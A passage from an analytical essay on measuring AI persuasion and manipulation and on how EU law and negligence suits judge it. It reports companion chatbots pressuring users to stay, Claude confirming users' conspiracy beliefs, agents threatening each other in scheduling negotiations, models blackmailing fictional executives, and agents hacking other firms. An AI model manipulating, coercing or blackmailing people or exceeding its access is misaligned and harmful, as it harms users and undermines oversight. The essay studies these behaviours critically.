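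| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Forty-three returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the AI's effect separately in each experiment, this coaching reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

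The same system has an effect of 13 points compared with an unrelated chat, but about 5 compared with an elite debater. If a campaign uses AI to contact voters it would otherwise have ignored, the larger figure is more relevant. If it uses AI to replace its canvassers, the difference to voters is closer to 6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly think that whether AI persuasion leaves people better informed depends on what it displaces.

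People who had the unrelated chat also spent time with a chatbot and answered the same questions twice, so comparing the groups removes any effect of doing those things. A comparison with people who had no conversation would leave that effect in.

None of the groups read a fixed text, which would have been a useful comparison because much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. A well-written page with the same 37 claims might therefore have produced much of the AI's effect. If such a page had raised agreement by 9 points, for example, the conversation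 would have added only 4.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing inaccuracy, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to their sense that the other side had made things up. A 13-point shift could therefore come from good reasons, false beliefs or both, and we can't tell which from its size.

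Some of the results record only whether participants changed sides, so the limits derived above apply. Among participants who at first opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with roughly 32% after talking to a human persuader. The share whom only the AI would have won over is therefore between roughly 16% and 48%, and the share whom only the human would have won over could be as high as roughly 32%. The AI was more persuasive on average, but the data don't show whether many people respond better to a human.

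In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

The timing of the measurement mattered even more than the choice of comparison. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations. The participants were paid volunteers typing messages to strangers, so these results may not apply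 to conversations with a trusted doctor or friend.

### Chatbots that object to a goodbye

Companion chatbots, which companies market as friends or partners, sometimes respond to a goodbye with emotional pressure to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, began by measuring how often this happens. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps, say goodbye and record the reply. Chatbots on five of the apps used some form of emotional pressure 37% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

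This audit shows what the chatbots write but not whether it keeps people from leaving, since GPT-4o played the user. To test that, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each participant got one of six replies at random and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people each saw one of these replies, though the neutral one was slightly different, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

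| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Messages the user then sent | Seconds the user stayed | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| It wants to say one more thing | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| It asks if the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
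| It says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every kind of pressure kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral goodbye did. Promising one more thing to say kept them longest, by a wide margin. It also made people least inclined to quit the app, although they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that monitored only complaints would therefore miss its most effective tactic. In a second experiment, this reply had about the same effect after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship with the chatbot.

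The extra messages are hard to interpret. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had replied to the pressure, and in three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were only being polite, but counting messages as engagement includes these repeated goodbyes. People didn't report enjoying the extra time, and curiosity and anger explained the effects better than enjoyment did. However, the researchers had told everyone to say goodbye after 15 minutes, so some participants may not have wanted to leave.

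None of these replies takes an option away. Even when the chatbot writes that it has grabbed the user's arm, the user can still press the button that ends the conversation. The chatbot's plea that it exists only for the user comes closest to a penalty for leaving, since it might make a kind person feel guilty, but people who received it stayed for less time than any other group that was pressured. The reply with the largest effect sets up a small mystery and makes no threat. A user who ignores it is no worse off than before the chatbot wrote anything.

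These experiments compare pressure with a friendly goodbye. If they had compared it with silence, some people might have waited for the chatbot to answer, and the measured effect would have been smaller.

### Conversations without a control group

Paid volunteers in a short experiment may not behave like someone who consults an assistant every night about a failing marriage. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's consumer service in December 2025, using a method that keeps individual conversations private.

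On their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. An interaction with an assistant is disempowering to the extent that it *moves* her toward any of these conditions. Judging this requires a comparison with how things would have been without the interaction, and a transcript doesn't contain that information.

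Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They found a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, such as when Claude confirmed that a government conspiracy was targeting the user. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

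They also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Without a control group, the study can still show that such conversations happen, how common they are, which topics they concern and who brought up what. In the conversations that might distort beliefs, users usually asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. But the study can't show what they would have believed without Claude. A man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him might have found an online forum where people agreed with him, or his sister might have talked him out of it. Claude may have made no difference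 in the first case, but may have done him serious harm in the second.

Sharma and colleagues say that their figures for actual disempowerment are probably lower limits, because people who regret following the assistant's advice may never return to mention it. This is a reasonable claim about how often users end up with distorted beliefs or take regrettable actions. It doesn't show that Claude caused at least that many cases, because some of these users would have reached the same belief or sent an equally regrettable message without it.

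The same problem affects the trend over time. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the new models, because the people who give ratings may have changed and users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

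User satisfaction cannot replace the missing comparison either. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. People are likely to be pleased when told they were right, whether or not they were. To learn what the assistant changed, a company could randomly give some users a version that asks what they value before it judges their partners. A few months later, the company could ask all the users what they did and whether they are glad they did it.

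### Threats between scheduling agents

Experiments on threats are easier to run when both sides are AI agents, because researchers can repeat the same negotiation thousands of times without frightening people. *Inter-Agent Influence* defines coercion as a process in which one agent alters the incentives attached to another's options by threatening and imposing costs. The target then changes its behaviour to avoid or reduce those costs. An AI agent may have no experiences that a cost could make worse, so the definition also covers damage to things the agent needs for its work, such as its tools or its performance record.

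In one of the tests, two AI assistants tried to agree on one of eight possible time slots for a meeting between their users. Each user was already busy during the other's favourite slot, and exactly one slot suited both. For each negotiation, the researchers gave the first assistant a score of 1 for its user's favourite slot, 0.5 for another acceptable slot, and 0 for an inconvenient slot or no meeting.

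| | Instructed to negotiate fairly | Instructed to coerce |
|---|---|---|
| First user gets the favourite slot | 2.7% | 53.5% |
| No meeting | 0% | 44.7% |
| First user's average score | 0.511 | 0.544 |

The assistant that used coercion got its way about twenty times as often, but nearly half of its negotiations failed, so its average score hardly improved. As the target, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the favourite slot in only 13% of the coercive negotiations, while Gemma 4 accepted it in 79% and GPT-5.4 mini in 73%.

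The average changed little, but the other user lost a lot. The first user's favourite slot always clashed with something in the other user's calendar, and a failed negotiation left both without a meeting. So by the same scoring, the other user got 0 in at least 98% of the coercive negotiations. When both assistants negotiated fairly, they nearly always found the slot that suited both users.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threats, however. The coercing assistant was also told not to give up its favourite slot, and refusing to compromise can make a negotiation fail even without threats. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third group of assistants that refuse to compromise but make no threats. A configuration mistake also stopped the coercive negotiations after 8 messages instead of 12, and every one that failed had reached this limit. Some might have ended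 in agreement with more time, so the researchers treat the measured gain as a minimum.

In tests where one agent needed another's approval for a request, the estimated effect of coercion was about 15 or 6 percentage points, depending on which runs the researchers compared. Choosing runs by what happened in them can undo the benefit of randomisation, because the groups being compared may no longer be alike.

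### From a changed choice to harm or coercion

Suppose again that 40% of customers share their contacts with the assistant's suggestion and 30% without it. In the earlier figures, a customer who kept her files and her privacy was at 100, and one who kept her files but gave up her contacts was at 70. If those values hold for everyone, each person whom the suggestion moves towards sharing loses 30 points and each person whom it moves away gains 30. The net loss per 100 customers is

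$$30(t-m)=30\times 10=300.$$

The experiment determines this number, but not how much harm the suggestion did to the people it harmed, which is $30t$ and could be anything from 300 to 1,200 points. The values also have to come from outside the experiment. If sharing contacts were good for the customers, perhaps because it let them recover a lost address book, the same ten percentage points would be a benefit.

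To decide whether the company coerced anyone, we have to know how the message influenced people as well as how many it influenced. The company could have raised the sharing rate from 30% to 40% by threatening to delete files that customers had paid to store, by lying about a deadline, or by truthfully describing a useful feature. An experiment can help distinguish these if it includes a message with the same information but no penalty. If 38% of people shared after reading that version, the penalty would account for only 2 of the 10 percentage points. We would still need to check customers' contracts to know whether the penalty left them worse off than they were entitled to be.

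A result of zero doesn't show that the company did nothing wrong either. If 30% of customers share their contacts with the message and 30% share without it, the message may have changed nobody's choice, or it may have moved as many as 30% towards sharing and an equal number away from it. Threats can also fail to change anyone's choice. Every customer might ignore them, and the models that blackmailed fictional executives had no real person to influence. If a customer had already decided to share her contacts when the threat arrived, an experiment would count her as someone who shares either way. The company still threatened her, and a regulator could establish that by reading the message and her contract.

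## Laws that ask what a person would otherwise have decided

If the storage company operated in the European Union, a regulator could judge its message under two laws that depend on what customers would otherwise have decided. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, and an older directive bans aggressive selling. In the United States, parents whose children died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots have sued the chatbot companies, and must show that the deaths would not have happened without the companies' wrongdoing.

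### The ban on manipulative systems

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator's page on the subject, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
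2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. They do this by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she takes one she "would not have otherwise taken".
4. What she does as a result causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

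The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give authoritative interpretations of the Act, as the Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

The Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too fast to notice. Amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of the other two kinds, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

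A technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission notes that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data (citing Carroll and colleagues) or learn them because people rate them more highly. But if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions, the second condition is not met. So a system that once produced a manipulative message by chance would probably not be banned, while one that had learned to send a million of them might be. A purely structural definition can't distinguish between these cases.

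The third and fourth conditions contain thresholds. An "appreciable" impairment is one that substantially reduces a person's ability to make an informed decision. To judge whether harm is "significant", the European Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects build up. A bruise isn't enough, and neither is a small effect on many people, because the effect on each individual must be significant. The app that wastes five seconds of each user's day would therefore fall outside the ban, however many users it has.

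In one of the Commission's examples, a provider builds a chatbot to help people live healthily. The chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise without rest or water, which they would not otherwise have done and which could foreseeably cause a heart attack. The ban applies if the provider failed to take suitable precautions, even if it never wanted this to happen.

Another chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. They feel worse for a while, but the Commission finds no significant harm because the long-term benefit to their health outweighs the discomfort. The Commission is measuring overall harm, as the counterfactual comparative account defines it, rather than harm in one respect, so the ban allows a system to bypass people's judgement if they end up better off.

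### Without what?

Applying the words "would not have otherwise taken" requires a baseline, and the European Commission's guidelines use three. For deceptive content, the Commission compares a person's behaviour with what she would have done if she had never encountered the system or the content. Elsewhere, it compares her behaviour with what she would have done without the manipulative techniques. When it distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, it considers what she might have decided if she had been fully aware of the influences on her.

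These baselines can give different answers. Suppose the assistant offers a customer extra storage in return for her contacts and adds, falsely, that the offer ends tonight. She accepts. She would have kept her contacts private without the conversation. She would have thought about it and accepted on Sunday without the false deadline. She would have refused out of irritation if she had known the deadline was a trick. The assistant changed her decision by the first and third baselines, but only the date by the second.

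The second reading seems best because the Act requires the *technique* to cause the decision. It would be odd to blame the lie for a decision that an honest offer would have produced a few days later.

Nobody can prove which of these things a particular customer would have done, because experiments can show only so much about one person. The European Commission therefore requires only a plausible causal link. It is enough that the system is capable of changing decisions in this way, given the available science and what people know about the system's use. A company or regulator can test what a system tends to do. This reading also drops Nozick's condition that the victim must give in, since a system could break the ban before anybody had done so.

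It is less clear that a court would agree. The Act's wording, "causing" people to take a decision, seems to require that this actually happen, and the Commission itself says that the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high.

### Exploiting a vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Here too the system must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and significant harm must be at least reasonably likely. But this ban leaves out the words about an impaired ability to decide and about a decision the person would not otherwise have taken.

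The European Commission explains only the first omission, saying that children and other vulnerable people are already less able to make informed decisions. It interprets "distorting" the same way in both bans, so both still depend on what a person would otherwise have decided.

In one example, a toy gives a child digital rewards and praise for completing increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Under the threat test, the toy only makes offers, since a child who refuses is no worse off than before. The ban still applies because the toy exploits her curiosity and her desire for rewards, and is likely to get her seriously hurt.

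Loneliness doesn't count as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely. So a regulator would have to use Article 5(1)(a) to judge a chatbot that plays on an adult's loneliness.

### Threats to consumers

A plain threat fits Article 5(1)(a) badly. If the storage company truthfully tells a customer that it will delete her files unless she shares her contacts, she understands her position, so it is hard to argue that the message impaired her ability to make an *informed* decision. The Commission mentions coercion when it describes material distortion, but coercion isn't among the techniques the Act lists.

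The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) explicitly covers threats. Under Article 8, a commercial practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence and this makes the average consumer significantly less free to choose or act, or is likely to. The practice must also cause him, or be likely to cause him, to take a decision about a product "that he would not have taken otherwise".

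The AI Act's wording closely resembles the directive's definition of material distortion, but Article 8 of the directive, on aggressive practices, protects a consumer's freedom to choose. *Commercial Practices, Aggressive*, in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, distinguishes this from the purpose of rules against misleading practices, which protect the basis of her choice. Philosophers separate deception from coercion in much the same way.

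The directive leaves coercion undefined, but Article 9 lists factors to take into account, including threatening language, persistence, the exploitation of a serious misfortune, and onerous barriers to ending a contract or switching to another trader. Another factor is any threat to do something the trader can't legally do, which gives regulators a legal baseline. The company's threat to delete the customer's files counts against it if she has paid for her storage, because the company can't lawfully delete them. This factor doesn't apply if her contract allowed free storage to end on Friday.

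A lawful threat can still be aggressive, because legality is only one factor. This helps with cases like blackmail, where someone threatens to do what he has a right to do. "Undue influence" extends the rule to traders who exploit a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, which resembles Frankfurt's idea of having someone in one's power.

The directive sets no minimum for harm. Authorities can stop an unfair practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence, so they may be able to act over a loss far too small to count under the AI Act. But the directive covers only traders' dealings with consumers, and only consumers' decisions about products.

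### The average consumer and the system that adapts

Under the directive, the decision that matters is normally that of an average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". If a trader targets a group, the average member of that group is used instead. A judge decides how this typical consumer would react. The directive's preamble states that this isn't a statistical test, so nobody has to show that a certain percentage of customers changed their minds.

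The baseline person is therefore partly an ideal, and real customers may be less careful. The Court of Justice has brought the ideal slightly closer to real customers. According to the European Commission, the court's 2024 ruling in *Compass Banca* made clear that the definition allows for cognitive biases.

Judging by the average consumer works reasonably well for an advertisement that everybody sees. But suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant has ten ways of asking customers for their contacts, such as appealing to guilt or to the fear of missing out, and each works on a different tenth of the customers. If the company sent everybody the same message, 90% would ignore it, and a judge could fairly conclude that the average consumer would too. An assistant that has learned which message works on whom can persuade every customer without sending any message that would persuade the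 average one.

A judge could instead treat the *choosing* of messages as the commercial practice. The average consumer also has a weakness that the assistant would find, so the practice as a whole is likely to change his decision. This seems a sensible way to apply the directive to adaptive systems.

For the AI Act, the European Commission also starts from an average individual, but allows authorities to consider specific people when manipulation is highly personalised. Considering specific people again raises the problem of proving what one person would have done. An experiment could still help by comparing customers who get the message chosen for them with customers who get one of the ten messages at random. In the example, 100% of the first group and 10% of the second would share their contacts.

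Tegan Cohen (2023) made a related criticism of the original proposal for the Act, arguing that concepts such as group-level vulnerability weren't tailored to what manipulative AI can do. Article 5(1)(b) still defines vulnerability by group, so the wider wording of Article 5(1)(a) has to cover people outside those groups.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. EU member states had until August 2025 to designate the authorities that enforce the Act. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Commission's AI Office gained its own powers over general-purpose AI models and prohibited practices on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm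 Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, about the safety of general-purpose models, their training data and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays an October report by Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, though lawyers disputed whether the Act covers such cases. None of these actions was about manipulating people's decisions.

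The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans to Article 5 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on those that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. The bans began to apply on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban on intimate images depends on consent and doesn't mention what anyone would otherwise have decided. The older test would not have worked here, because the person in the picture may not have decided anything.

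### But for the chatbot

A fine doesn't compensate anybody, and the Commission's guidelines leave compensation to other laws. In a negligence case, a claimant normally has to show that she would not have suffered the injury *but for* the defendant's breach of duty. The court takes events as they happened, replaces the careless act with a careful one, and considers whether the injury would probably still have occurred. In civil cases "probably" means more likely than not, so the test is

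$$P(\text{no injury if the defendant had taken care}\mid\text{what happened})>\tfrac12.$$

This is the probability of necessity with a threshold of one half. For the customer who shared her contacts after the assistant suggested it, that probability was between 25% and 100%. An experiment alone couldn't settle her claim, so a court would need evidence about her in particular.

The baseline is partly a prediction and partly a moral standard. Suppose a man drives at 50 in a 30 zone and hits a child who runs into the road. The court considers what would have happened if he had driven at 30, not if he had stayed at home. If he would have hit her just as hard at 30, his speeding didn't cause the injury.

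The but-for test gives the wrong answer when there are two causes and each would have been enough by itself. If two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, neither person counts as a cause under the test. Courts commonly make an exception and hold both liable. For liability, courts also require that the injury not be too remote from the breach. Suicide is a difficult case because courts have traditionally treated it as the victim's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, though they recognise exceptions.

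In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son. She alleged that the company's companion chatbots had drawn him into a harmful dependence. The company argued mainly that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote as free speech. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the boy would have lived without the chatbots.

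Causation is more openly disputed in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a sixteen-year-old filed in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The company said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use.

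The earlier suicidal thoughts are evidence about the baseline but don't settle it, since many people who have such thoughts survive. The 100 messages suggest that one more referral would have made no difference, which helps OpenAI. But they also suggest that the system had detected the danger, so the parents can propose another baseline, in which it ended the conversations or alerted someone. Which baseline applies depends on what OpenAI had a duty to do. The dispute over Bob's car also depended on which alternatives were considered, since the verdict changed once "alert the driver" was one of the options.

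California juries decide whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Under the state's standard instruction, conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

### Four cases under three laws

The laws give different answers about cases that the philosophical definitions also found difficult.

| Case | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Consumer directive | Negligence claim |
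|---|---|---|---|
| Company openly threatens to delete files a customer has paid to store | Probably not covered | Probably aggressive | Only if giving in led to an injury that the law compensates |
| Assistant frightens a smoker into quitting with invented statistics | Not covered if she ends up healthier | Covered only if it affects a decision about a product | No injury |
| Companion chatbot delays a user's goodbye by a minute or two | Not covered, unless such tactics add up to serious harm | Depends on whether staying counts as a decision about a product | No injury |
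| Journalist drops a story because a company could close her account | No manipulative technique | Probably no practice that applies pressure | No breach of duty |

All three laws use a counterfactual, but a changed decision is not enough to break any of them. Each also requires a particular kind of wrong: a manipulative technique, an aggressive practice or a breach of duty. An AI system therefore does not break any of them merely by changing thousands of minds with accurate arguments. The AI Act and negligence law also require harm, so the smoker has no complaint under either, even though the assistant lied to her.

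Like the structural definitions, these laws do little for the journalist because the company hasn't done anything to her yet. The directive's concern with barriers to switching comes closest to her problem. She could object if the company had made it needlessly hard to leave, and a customer who can leave easily has less to fear from a closed account.
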